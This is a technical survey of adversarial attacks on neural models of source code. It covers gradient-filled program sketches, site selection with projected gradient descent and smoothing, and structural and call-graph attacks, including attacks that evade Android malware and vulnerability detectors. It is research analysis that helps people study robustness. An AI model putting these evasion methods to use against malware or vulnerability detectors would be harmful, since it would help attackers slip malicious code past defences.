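Rewriting a `for` loop without braces as a `while` loop moves the increment after the loop body, adds braces and shifts most of the tokens. Blending the two versions position by position would mix unrelated tokens, such as a bracket with a variable, and a linear estimate of the effect of so many simultaneous changes would probably be poor. Swapping two statements raises the same problem.

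The attacker doesn't need a gradient estimate for a single loop, because there is only one obvious `while` version and the attacker can run the model on it once. Gradients save work when there are thousands of alternatives.

Bielik and Vechev (2020) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*. They trained models to predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, and sorted program edits into replacing a word at one position, renaming something everywhere, and "sequence substitutions", which cover everything else, such as adding dead code or reordering statements. They write that gradient search works for replacing and renaming but not for sequence substitutions, so their attack samples edits at random. Structural edits were also about 70 times slower to apply than renaming (7 seconds for the whole training set, against 0.1 seconds), because each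 program had to be converted from the model's input format back to source code and then processed again.

### Leaving the names blank

Ramakrishnan and colleagues work around the missing derivative by splitting each edit into two steps. They first apply the transformation to the syntax tree with its new names left blank, which produces a program sketch. They then use the gradient to fill the blanks, called holes. DAMP's unused declaration already had this form, since its structure was fixed and only the name could vary. Sketches extend the method to any transformation that introduces a name or a string. For example, an attacker can wrap a method in a try-catch statement and use the gradient to choose a name for the variable that holds the caught exception.

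Formally, a transformation $t$ takes a parameter $r$ and a program $x$ and returns an edited program $t(r, x)$. For a renaming, $r$ is the new name. A sequence $q$ of $k$ transformations, each with its parameter, turns $x$ into

$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)))$$

If $\mathcal{Q}^k$ is the set of all such sequences, a $k$-adversary is an attacker who finds the one that does the most damage:

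$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} J(\theta, q(x), y)$$

The number $k$ counts transformations, not changed tokens, so renaming a variable that occurs nine times uses one of the $k$ steps.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues approximate this maximum as follows:

1. Record the original program as the worst one found so far.
2. Choose a sequence of $k$ transformations and apply it to the syntax tree without parameters, which gives a sketch $z$.
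3. Put a placeholder token in each hole, using a separate placeholder for each name that the attack has to choose, and convert the sketch into the model's input format.
4. Run the model forward and backward once, and take DAMP's untargeted gradient step on the one-hot vectors at the placeholders.
5. For each placeholder, average the gradients over all its occurrences and choose the vocabulary entry with the highest value.
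6. Compute the loss of the completed program, and keep the program if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Go back to step 2 with the next sequence.

The search for names is shallower than DAMP's. It tests one candidate per hole and has no second round, so if the gradient ranks the wrong name first, the attack never tries another. The starting point may also make the estimate less accurate. Ordinary training programs have no holes, so in a normally trained model the placeholder's embedding probably stays close to its random initial value. The gradient then describes the loss around an arbitrary point that may be far from any real name's embedding.

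### Two holes, two names

Suppose an attacker renames both variables in `if (x > 0) y = false`. The sketch is

`if (hole1 > 0) hole2 = false`

If both holes received the name `count`, the program would compare `count` with zero and then set it to `false`. Java would reject this because a variable can't be both a number and a boolean. Python would accept the equivalent code and overwrite the number. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore require different holes to have different names.

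The constraint means that the best name for one hole can depend on the other. Suppose the gradient gives these scores:

| Name | Score in hole 1 | Score in hole 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `count` | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| `done` | 0.7 | 0.2 |

`count` is the best choice for each hole on its own. If the attack fills hole 1 first, it puts `count` there and `done` in hole 2, for a total of 1.1. Swapping the two gives 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm, which Wang and colleagues use to rename many identifiers at once, would find the better assignment.

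Even when the holes are given distinct names, the program can still be invalid, because a name can collide with a variable already in the method. DAMP checks for this kind of collision. When $k = 1$, it is the only kind possible, because there is only one name to choose.

### How fast the search grows

A set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations gives $|\mathcal{T}|^k$ sequences of length $k$. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight transformations, so there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of length five. Each sequence produces a sketch, and seven of the eight transformations leave a hole in it for a name or string from a vocabulary of 15,000 entries. Even ignoring the choice of site, an attacker who tried every filling of every length-five sketch would have to test $(7 \times 15{,}000 + 1)^5$ programs, or about $10^{25}$. Filling the holes by gradient takes one forward and one backward pass per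 sketch, so the attacker has to process only 32,768 sketches for each program.

Trying all 32,768 sequences would still take too long. For code2seq, ten sequences for each of 20,000 test programs took 10 minutes to generate, 120 minutes to fill in using gradients and 60 minutes to evaluate. At the same rate, the full set would take about 432 days for one model and one dataset.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also prove that the $k$-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the input size, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, which includes all of NP. They note that finding adversarial examples for images is NP-complete.

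The proof encodes a known hard problem about finite automata, which are machines that read a string one letter at a time and move between a fixed number of states. The problem is to decide whether any string leaves all the automata in a given set in an accepting state. The constructed program has one variable per automaton, which stores that automaton's current state. The only transformation that has any effect takes a letter as its parameter and updates each variable to the state its automaton enters after reading that letter. The loss is 1 if all the stored states are accepting and 0 otherwise, so an adversary who can maximise the loss can solve the automata problem.

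In a small example with a one-letter alphabet, one automaton accepts strings whose length leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, and the other accepts strings whose length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The program begins as `v1 = 0; v2 = 0`. Each transformation adds 1 to both values, wrapping `v1` to 0 at 2 and `v2` to 0 at 3. The loss first reaches 1 after five steps. With three more automata that work the same way for 5, 7 and 11, the adversary would need 2,309 steps.

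The theorem implies that attackers can't expect an efficient method to find the exact worst program in every case, which justifies using heuristics. It is less relevant to the attacks that people actually run, because the proof uses an artificial loss function and lets $k$ grow as large as $n^m$ for $m$ automata with up to $n$ states. If $k$ stays at 5, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the number of transformations and the size of the vocabulary. The size of the search alone explains the 432 days.

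### The tree and the model's input

The transformations work on whole syntax trees, but the two attacked models take different inputs. The seq2seq network takes a sequence of subtokens, and code2seq takes a sample of the paths between leaves. After each transformation, external tools have to convert the tree into one of these formats. Parsers and path extractors are not differentiable, so the gradient can be propagated from the loss back to the token embeddings but not to the tree.

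Code2seq samples paths from the syntax tree, and if none of the sampled paths starts or ends at a given hole, the network's input doesn't include the placeholder and the gradient there is zero. Converting back and forth is also slow, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues generate the sketches for training in advance.

### What the gradient adds to each transformation

To measure how much the gradient contributed, Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled the same kinds of sketch once with a random token and once with a token chosen using the gradient. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on Java-small, one of the two Java datasets, from starting scores of 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq.

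| Transformation | What fills the hole | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code, `if (false) { int hole = 0; }` | variable name | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | printed text | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | field name | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | variable name | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
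| Rename a parameter | parameter name | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with a comparison such as `"hole" == "hole"` | text on both sides | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a while loop by one step | no hole | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrap the method in try-catch | exception variable | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Both columns for a model include the effect of the new structure, so the difference between them is the effect of choosing tokens by gradient instead of at random. Wrapping a method in try-catch with a random exception name lowers seq2seq's score by 2.5 points, and choosing the name by gradient lowers it by another 6.9. Averaged over all eight transformations, seq2seq loses 1.5 points with random filling and 4.3 with gradient filling, while code2seq loses 1.2 and 3.9. The comparison is fairly even because each method proposes one token per hole, although the gradient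 method needs an extra backward pass.

Loop unrolling works as a control because it has no hole to fill using the gradient, so the two columns agree. The effect is tiny on both models, partly because the figures are averages over the whole test set, including methods that can't be unrolled because they have no while loop. Renaming a field in code2seq is the odd case, because there is a hole but using the gradient to fill it works no better than chance.

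The structure also affects how much a name can lower the model's performance. Dead code and print statements both add one statement with one hole at the beginning or end of the method. On code2seq, the best print statement found using the gradient lowered performance by 10.2 points, while the best dead code lowered it by only 2.9. The gradient can only score fillings for an existing sketch, so the attacker has to build both sketches and compare the results to learn that the print statement works better. More generally, the attacker has to enumerate or sample syntax-tree shapes and use the gradient to choose the leaves.

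### Five transformations in a row

For $k = 1$, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried all eight transformations on each test program and kept the one with the highest loss. For $k = 5$, they drew ten of the 32,768 possible sequences at random and again kept the one with the highest loss. The table shows the F1 scores of normally trained models under each attack.

| Model and dataset | No attack | $k=1$, random | $k=1$, gradient | $k=5$, random | $k=5$, gradient |
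|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java-small | 37.8 | 29.5 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 | 21.7 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| seq2seq, Py150 (Python) | 34.3 | 29.3 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 16.5 |
| code2seq, Java-small | 41.4 | 29.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 12.1 |
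| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 15.6 |
| code2seq, Py150 (Python) | 39.7 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 |

The short and long attacks had a similar number of sketches (eight and ten), so most of the extra damage at $k = 5$ probably comes from making more edits to each program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that one gradient-filled transformation is often stronger than five randomly filled ones. For the normally trained models, this holds in four of the eight rows. They also report that loop unrolling, which has no effect on seq2seq when used alone, strengthens other transformations when combined with them, possibly because unrolling copies the loop body, so variables in it occur more often and renaming one later changes more of the input.

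To check whether 10 sequences out of 32,768 were enough, Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled up to 50 against one model, a seq2seq network that they had already trained to resist the attack. The model's F1 score fell from 37.8 by 8.1 points with 10 sequences, 9.3 with 20, 9.9 with 30, 10.2 with 40 and 10.4 with 50. They conclude that the attack's strength saturates quickly.

The curve should flatten somewhat because the strongest individual transformations appear early in the sampling. If each step is equally likely to be any of the eight transformations, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten random sequences includes try-catch wrapping. Rare combinations could still do much more harm, since 50 sequences cover only 0.15% of the total. The $k = 5$ scores are therefore best read as upper limits on what these models would score against a true 5-adversary.

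### Can a gradient choose the structure itself?

Graph neural networks seem to offer a way, because they turn structure into numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has a 1 in position $(i, j)$ if an edge connects node $i$ to node $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The network's loss has a derivative with respect to each entry. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which is about attacks on graph networks in general, states the first-order estimate for changing one edge:

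$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial A_{ij}} \cdot M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is $1$ for adding the edge and $-1$ for removing it. This is the counterpart of the score for replacing a name. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, used such gradients in an attack called GradArgmax, which changes the edges with the largest gradients and adds or deletes each one depending on the sign. The attack has to consider every pair of nodes, so a graph with 300 nodes has 90,000 possible changes.

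The edges of a syntax tree can't be added or removed arbitrarily, one at a time, as friendships in a social network can. In the tree for `if (x > 0) y = false`, deleting the edge between the conditional and the comparison leaves an `if` without a condition. Adding an edge from the comparison to `y` gives `y` two parents, and no parser produces such a tree. Bielik and Vechev reject edge-editing attacks for code for this reason.

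An attacker could restrict the matrix $M$ to changes that a valid transformation makes and add up the estimates for all the affected edges. One backward pass would then rank many structural edits. But the attacker would still have to list the edits beforehand, and the sum would ignore interactions among possibly dozens of edges. New nodes would need separate treatment because they have no row in the original matrix.

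There seems to be no convincing attack on a source-code model that uses gradients to guide syntax-tree transformations. Yang and colleagues' survey of 79 papers up to 2024 divides white-box attacks on code models into those that use embedding gradients and those that relax the discrete choice into a continuous one. Both kinds operate on tokens. This gap is notable because the survey also reports that code models are most sensitive to structural changes in syntax.

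### Call graphs, the nearest case

The closest attempts target malware detectors that read a function call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge is a call. This graph is easier to edit than a syntax tree because a program can contain calls that it never executes. *NatGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that hides such calls in a try-catch construction, which adds edges to the graph without changing what the malware does. Removing nodes or edges is harder because, according to *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023), it would not preserve the program's functionality.

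Gradient guidance has had mixed results. *MANIS* compares two ways of attacking such a detector on Drebin, a collection of malicious Android apps. One uses the sign of the gradient to guide the insertion of new nodes, and the other picks the nodes with the most influence over their neighbours. According to the 2023 survey, the gradient method caused a misclassification rate of 33.4%, while the simpler heuristic reached 72.2%.

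*Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection* (2021) presents HRAT, the attack that comes closest to choosing structural changes by gradient. HRAT can add an edge, rewire one, insert a node or delete a node. When it deletes a function, it connects each of the function's callers to everything the function called, so the deletion need not break the app. According to the HRAT project's page on its problem formulation, reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward, selects the type of edit, and a gradient search then selects the nodes or edges. Each change carries a negative reward ($-1$ for an added edge and $-2$ for an inserted node), so the attack learns to make few changes.

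In experiments on more than 30,000 apps, HRAT had a success rate of over 90% when it changed only the graph, and of up to 100% in most cases when it changed the app itself. The gradient here selects parts of a program's structure, but not the type of edit. A call graph also leaves out everything inside the functions, including the loops and conditions that a source-code model would process.

A gradient attack on a graph may also fail to produce a program. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) used gradients to alter the adjacency matrices of control-flow graphs, which record the order in which parts of a program can run. The researchers state that they could not turn the altered graphs into working programs because they had no source code for the malware. Their results show that the classifier is sensitive to changes in its input, but a malware author could not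 use the altered graphs directly.

### Structural attacks without gradients

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the crudest kind of tree edit. Its subtree attack parses a program, picks a random non-leaf node, deletes everything below it and turns the rest back into text. If it picks the comparison in `x = b if b > a else a`, the condition disappears and Python can't parse the line. Because the attack does not preserve behaviour, its results need to be read differently from the others in this section. The table shows scores before and after the attack. BLEU measures how closely a translation between Java and C# matches a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100.

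| Model | Clone detection (F1) | Defect detection (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 95.00 → 95.28 | 62.88 → 62.37 | 76.61 → 42.54 |
| PLBART | 93.60 → 93.98 | 63.16 → 62.26 | 80.69 → 10.53 |
| CodeT5 | 95.00 → 95.29 | 65.78 → 62.77 | 81.95 → 47.69 |
| UniXcoder | 91.36 → 89.75 | 62.34 → 60.72 | 76.59 → 37.59 |

Chen and colleagues write that the attack harms every model in both detection tasks, but three of the four models improved slightly at clone detection. The large drops in translation scores are hard to interpret because a faithful translation of a program with a missing part also omits that part, and loses points against a reference that contains it. In defect detection, deleting code may remove the defect.

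Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, come much closer to program sketches. Their attack, GraphCodeAttack, collects a model's predictions on a set of programs and looks for fragments of syntax tree that occur mostly with one prediction. For two classes, the score of a single fragment $P$ is

$$q(P) = -(a_0 a_1 + b_0 b_1)$$

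where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the numbers of programs in class 0 and class 1 that contain the fragment, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the numbers that don't. Suppose each class has ten programs. A fragment that occurs in nine programs of one class and one of the other scores $-(9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9) = -18$. A fragment that occurs in five of each scores $-50$, so the attack prefers the first.

The fragments have blanks where names, constants or operators would go. GraphCodeAttack fills these with a separate language model, which suggests code that fits the surrounding program, and inserts the result as dead code. It focuses more on choosing structures and less on choosing leaves than Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack does. It uses the target model's behaviour to decide which structures to insert, and the contents only have to look plausible. Against GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, the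 attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for CARROT and 61.5% for ALERT, two earlier attacks that also work without gradients. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether using gradients to fill the same fragments would have worked better.

Structural edits can also succeed without holes to fill. Rath and colleagues attack vulnerability detectors that read program graphs. They convert between for and while loops, split, negate and reorder conditions, and split assignments. They avoid dead code because reviewers and analysis tools can spot it, and they point out that renaming may leave the graphs of control and data dependencies unchanged. Their attacker sees only the detector's label for a function, vulnerable or not, yet the attack evades detection at a rate of up to 53.04%. This is a maximum, and the task differs from naming methods, but it suggests that the near-zero effect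 of loop unrolling does not generalize to all structural edits.

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts the structures in a function and samples the type of edit in proportion to these counts, with control-flow structures weighted by 1.8. In a function with two loops and four other structures, this raises the chance of editing a loop from 33% to 47%. The attack alternates between such edits and renamings. When one kind of edit stops making progress, the attack applies the other kind to the best program the first has produced. Its average success rate was 26.05% higher than that of the baselines, ALERT and the dead-code attack DIP, which each use only one kind of edit. HogVul is a black-box attack, and its "masking-based gradient analysis" only looks for the place where an edit would lower the detector's confidence most.

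## Choosing where in the program to edit

A well-chosen name can fail because it is in the wrong place. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill holes by gradient but choose the sites at random, and Srikant and colleagues illustrate the cost with a short Python method:

```python
def __call__(self, *a, **ka):
    for key, value in dict(*a, **ka).items(): setattr(self, key, value)
    return self
```

Given a method without its name, a seq2seq network correctly predicted the name "call". The random-site attack renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, which did not change the prediction. An attack that also optimizes the site picked the parameter `a` instead. Renaming `a` to `copies` did not change the prediction either, but a version of the attack that smooths the loss (explained below) found the name `datetime`, which changed the prediction to "create".

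Srikant and colleagues call choosing where to edit "site selection" and choosing which tokens to put there "site perturbation". Yefet's and Ramakrishnan's attacks use gradients only to choose the tokens.

The choice of site and the choice of tokens depend on each other. Suppose an attacker may edit only one of two sites. The tokens currently proposed would raise the loss by 0.2 at site A and 0.3 at site B, but the best possible tokens would raise it by 0.9 at A and 0.4 at B. An attacker who chooses the site first, based on the current tokens, picks B and can then raise the loss by at most 0.4.

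An attacker allowed one edit can try every site, but choosing five of 20 sites gives 15,504 possible sets, each with its own best tokens.

### Writing the edit as a formula

Srikant and colleagues explain their method with a function of two lines:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites. The attacker can rename `b`, rename `r`, or insert a print statement at the start, in the middle or at the end. Srikant and colleagues count 12 positions and place `b` at positions 3 and 9, which fits the following layout, without the function's name or punctuation:

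| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | `def` | print 1 | `b` | `=` | `0` | print 2 | `r` | `=` | `b` | `+` | `5` | print 3 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vector $z$ has a 1 wherever the attacker edits the program. Here the attacker renames `b` and adds a print statement at the end. A one-hot vector $u_i$ for each position specifies the new token. If $u_3$ and $u_9$ stand for `world` and $u_{12}$ for `set`, the program becomes

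```python
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

and in the illustration the prediction changes from "foo" to "delete". With the original tokens also written as one-hot vectors, the edited program is

$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k, \quad z_i \in \{0, 1\}, \quad u_i \text{ one-hot}$$

At each position, $1 - z_i$ keeps the old token and $z_i$ adds the new one. For an inserted statement, the formula applies only to the token the attacker can choose, which here is the printed string.

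The two occurrences of `b` have to change together. Renaming only the one at position 3 would give `world = 0` followed by `r = b + 5`, and Python would stop because `b` no longer has a value. Srikant and colleagues therefore set $z_3 = z_9$. Both occurrences must also get the same new name, so $u_3 = u_9$, although their printed constraints omit this.

The budget as printed also needs a small correction. If $k$ limits the sum over all 12 positions, renaming `b` uses two units, so an attacker with $k = 1$ can't do it. Srikant and colleagues describe $k$ as the number of sites, so the consistent reading is that $z$ has one entry per site, and we use that form from here on. With the five sites in the order `b`, `r`, print 1, print 2, print 3, the edit above is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, which uses two units of the budget.

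### The sign of the attack loss

Srikant and colleagues write the attack as a minimization over $z$ and $u$, and specify the attack loss as the cross-entropy on the predicted output. Taken literally, this would make the network more confident in its original answer. An untargeted attack has to minimize the negative cross-entropy,

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(z, u) = -J(\theta, P', y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid P')$$

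which is lowest when the network gives the correct name $y$ almost no probability. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, an earlier paper that Srikant and colleagues cite for their method, state the minus sign explicitly.

### From switches to dials

Gradient descent can't adjust a variable that must be exactly 0 or 1. Srikant and colleagues therefore use a continuous relaxation, which lets each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and lets each $u_i$ spread its weight over several tokens, as long as the weights add up to 1. A site with $z_i = 0.5$ and equal weight on `world` and `get` gives the network an embedding that is half `b`, a quarter `world` and a quarter `get`.

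Let $h_i$ be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the mixed token vector at site $i$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = h_i \cdot (u_i - P_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = z_i \, h_i$$

For a variable that occurs several times, the attacker sums the terms. When $z = 0$ and $u_i$ is one-hot, the derivative for $z_i$ equals, up to sign, the first-order estimate that HotFlip and DAMP use to rank replacements. An attacker can thus use the same kind of estimate to compare names at a site and to compare sites.

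The derivative for $u_i$ contains the factor $z_i$, so it is zero when $z_i = 0$ and gives no information about which token would suit site $i$. In the example with sites A and B, an attacker who moved straight to $z = (0, 1)$ would never find the better token for A. With $z = (0.4, 0.6)$, the tokens at both sites can keep improving, and A may overtake B later.

### Projecting back into the budget

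Projected gradient descent (PGD) alternates between two operations. It first moves $z$ and $u$ a small step against the gradient. The step can push a weight above 1 or break the budget, so PGD then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Because no constraint involves both $z$ and $u$, the attack can project them separately. With $[\,\cdot\,]_{0}^{1}$ for cutting every entry off at 0 and 1, the projection for the sites is

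$$z' = \begin{cases} [z]_0^1 & \text{if these entries add up to at most } k \\ [z - \mu]_0^1 & \text{otherwise, with } \mu > 0 \text{ chosen so that they add up to } k \end{cases}$$

and the projection for the tokens is

$$u_i' = \max(0,\, u_i - \tau_i), \quad \text{with } \tau_i \text{ chosen so that the entries add up to } 1$$

Srikant and colleagues swap $z$ and $u$ in the two formulas in their appendix. As printed, the site weights add up to 1 whatever the budget, and the token weights at a single site can add up to $k$. This looks like a typo, since the proof directly below sets up both problems correctly. Xu and colleagues derive the formula for $z$ given here, for an attack that chooses which edges of a graph to add or remove.

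Take $z = (0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$ with $k = 1$. The entries add up to 1.6, which is 0.6 too much. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives $(0.7, 0.4, -0.1)$, but setting the negative entry to 0 leaves a sum of 1.1. Subtracting $\mu = 0.25$ instead, and again setting the negative entry to 0, gives $(0.65, 0.35, 0)$, which adds up to 1. Bisection finds $\mu$ by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. Starting from the range Xu and colleagues recommend, here −0.9 to 0.9, 11 halvings find $\mu$ to within 0.001.

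### Getting a real program back

After the last step, the attacker has weights such as $(0.65, 0.35, 0)$ and still needs a program. One option is to keep the $k$ largest entries. Srikant and colleagues instead treat the weights as probabilities and sample from them. If the attack samples each site independently, these are the possible outcomes:

| Sites edited | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first | 42.25% |
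| Only the second | 12.25% |
| Both | 22.75% |
| Neither | 22.75% |

The projection keeps the *expected* number of edits within the budget, but a single draw can exceed it. With a budget of one edit and two sites whose probabilities add up to 1, a draw is as likely to edit both sites as neither. The problem remains with larger budgets. With 20 sites at probability 0.25 each and $k = 5$, about 38% of draws would edit more than five sites.

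Srikant and colleagues say only that they use randomized sampling. They don't explain what they do with a sample that exceeds the limit on edited sites or one that edits nothing. If they kept samples that exceeded the limit, their attack would sometimes have edited more sites than the baseline they compared it with.

Xu and colleagues draw several samples, discard those over budget and keep the one with the lowest attack loss. In the example, the chance that none of 20 samples has exactly one edit is less than one in a million.

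Sampling the tokens requires a similar precaution. Srikant and colleagues describe drawing each element of $z$ and $u$ from a Bernoulli distribution, i.e. a separate yes-or-no draw for each. If a site has weights of 0.65 and 0.35 on two tokens, separate draws would select both tokens or neither 45.5% of the time. Drawing one token according to the weights avoids this.

### Joint and alternating optimization

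Joint optimization updates $z$ and $u$ in the same step, so each update uses the other variable's old value. Alternating optimization updates $z$ with the tokens fixed, then updates $u$ for the newly weighted sites. Each alternating iteration takes about twice as much computation because it needs a separate gradient for each variable.

Srikant and colleagues ran alternating optimization for 3 iterations and joint optimization for 10. If each half of an alternating iteration takes one gradient step, that is 6 gradients versus 10. They found that joint optimization needed nearly 10 iterations to converge, and suggest that it gets stuck in poor local optima while alternating optimization explores the loss more aggressively. Even with alternating optimization, a site whose weight falls to zero gives no gradient for its token.

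### Smoothing the loss

Srikant and colleagues plotted the attack loss around one sample program and found a jagged surface, on which a gradient can point in a direction that is useful only for a tiny step. Randomized smoothing replaces the loss at a point with its average over nearby points:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi, \tau}\left[\ell_{\text{attack}}(z + \mu \xi,\; u + \mu \tau)\right]$$

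Here $\xi$ and $\tau$ are random vectors of length at most 1, and $\mu$ is now the size of the noise, not the number subtracted in the projection.

The function $|x|$ shows what averaging does. Its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Averaged over uniform noise between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, it becomes

$$\frac{x^2}{2\mu} + \frac{\mu}{2} \qquad \text{for } |x| \le \mu$$

and the slope now rises gradually as $x / \mu$. The sharp corner has become a small bowl.

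In the experiments, $\mu$ is 0.01, and each smoothed loss uses 10 random draws. Srikant and colleagues add noise only to $u$ because they found this helped the attack most. Adding noise to $u_i$ mixes in a little of every row of the embedding table. The random signs largely cancel, so the network's input moves by roughly 1% of a typical embedding or less. If such a small shift makes a large difference to the attack, the unsmoothed gradients must often be unreliable.

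### When a mixture looks better than any program

The relaxed problem can have a better solution than any real program. Suppose an attacker can give a variable one of three names, `row`, `col` or `tmp`, with the embeddings $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. In this toy model, an embedding $(x, y)$ raises the cross-entropy by

$$x(2 - x) + 0.6\,y$$

Neither `row` nor `col` raises it, and `tmp` raises it by 0.6. The optimum of the relaxed problem is a mixture of 42.5% `col` and 57.5% `tmp`, which has the embedding $(0.85, 0.575)$ and raises it by 1.32, more than twice as much as the best real name. But a single name drawn from this mixture is `col` 42.5% of the time, which gives no rise, so the average rise is only 0.345.

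Drawing several names and testing each would make the attack succeed here, because `tmp` would almost certainly be among them. It would not help if the useful names had almost no weight. Srikant and colleagues don't report the loss before and after sampling, so the difference between the two in their experiments is unknown.

Two of the same researchers, Sijia Liu and Shiyu Chang, later worked on the problem for ordinary text in *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022). It calls the plain relaxation an "inexact problem formulation". Its attack keeps continuous weights for sites and words, but the network never processes a blend of words. At each step, the attack draws 20 real texts from those weights, computes the gradient at each text and averages the results.

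This removes the mixtures but keeps the straight-line assumption. In the toy model, the gradient at `tmp` is $(2, 0.6)$, which predicts that switching to `col` would raise the loss by another 3.4, but the switch lowers it by 0.6.

### Results on Python and Java

Srikant and colleagues attacked a seq2seq network that predicts function names. They used 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java programs for which the network had predicted the whole name correctly. They measured success by output tokens, so their success rate isn't comparable with DAMP's, which is based on whole names. Their baseline was Ramakrishnan and colleagues' random-site attack.

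| Attack | Python, $k=1$ | Python, $k=5$ | Java, $k=1$ | Java, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random site (baseline) | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint, smoothed | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

The smoothed alternating attack performs best in every column. The 52% advantage reported in the paper's abstract is the attack's relative gain over the baseline on Python at $k = 1$. The corresponding gains are 38% on Python at $k = 5$, and 27% and 22% on Java.

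The comparison may overstate the new attack's advantage. Srikant and colleagues describe the baseline as picking one or five sites at random and optimizing the tokens there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' own attack kept the most damaging of eight or ten sketches for each program. Srikant and colleagues don't mention this selection, and without it the baseline would be weaker than the published attack. However, they report reproducing Ramakrishnan and colleagues' F1 results.

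They also dropped two of the eight transformations, loop unrolling and try-catch wrapping, because of their "negligible effect". That description fits loop unrolling, but try-catch wrapping did more damage to seq2seq than any other single transformation in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' Java experiment. Neither attack could use it, so the omission doesn't clearly favour either one, though the success rates might have been higher with it.

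### How much of the gain comes from location

The unsmoothed alternating attack chooses tokens the same way as the baseline, so its advantage over the baseline is the best available measure of how much site selection contributes. The rest of the gain over the baseline appears only with smoothing.

| Dataset and budget | Gain from choosing sites | Further gain from smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Python, $k=1$ | 3.29 points | 7.09 points |
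| Python, $k=5$ | 6.03 points | 8.15 points |
| Java, $k=1$ | 3.02 points | 3.13 points |
| Java, $k=5$ | 0.25 points | 7.12 points |

Smoothing adds more than site selection in all four cases, though only barely on Java at $k = 1$. On Java at $k = 5$, the gain from site selection is too small to mean much with 2,300 programs.

The experiment doesn't include a random-site attack with smoothing. Srikant and colleagues smooth only the token variables, so smoothing might have helped the random-site baseline as much as it helped their own attack. Or better tokens might make the best sites easier to recognize, and then the two improvements would depend on each other. The published results don't show which is the case. They support the claim that optimizing sites helps, but not that it accounts for most of the improvement.

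With 10 random draws per gradient, the smoothed alternating attack needs about 60 gradients per program, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues compute one per sketch. This extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because the smoothed joint attack uses about 100 gradients and does worse, and Srikant and colleagues found that extra iterations did not help the baseline. But at $k = 1$ in a function with 20 sites, an attacker could test a gradient-chosen token at every site with 20 runs of the model. Comparing the attack with this simple search would show how well it chooses sites.

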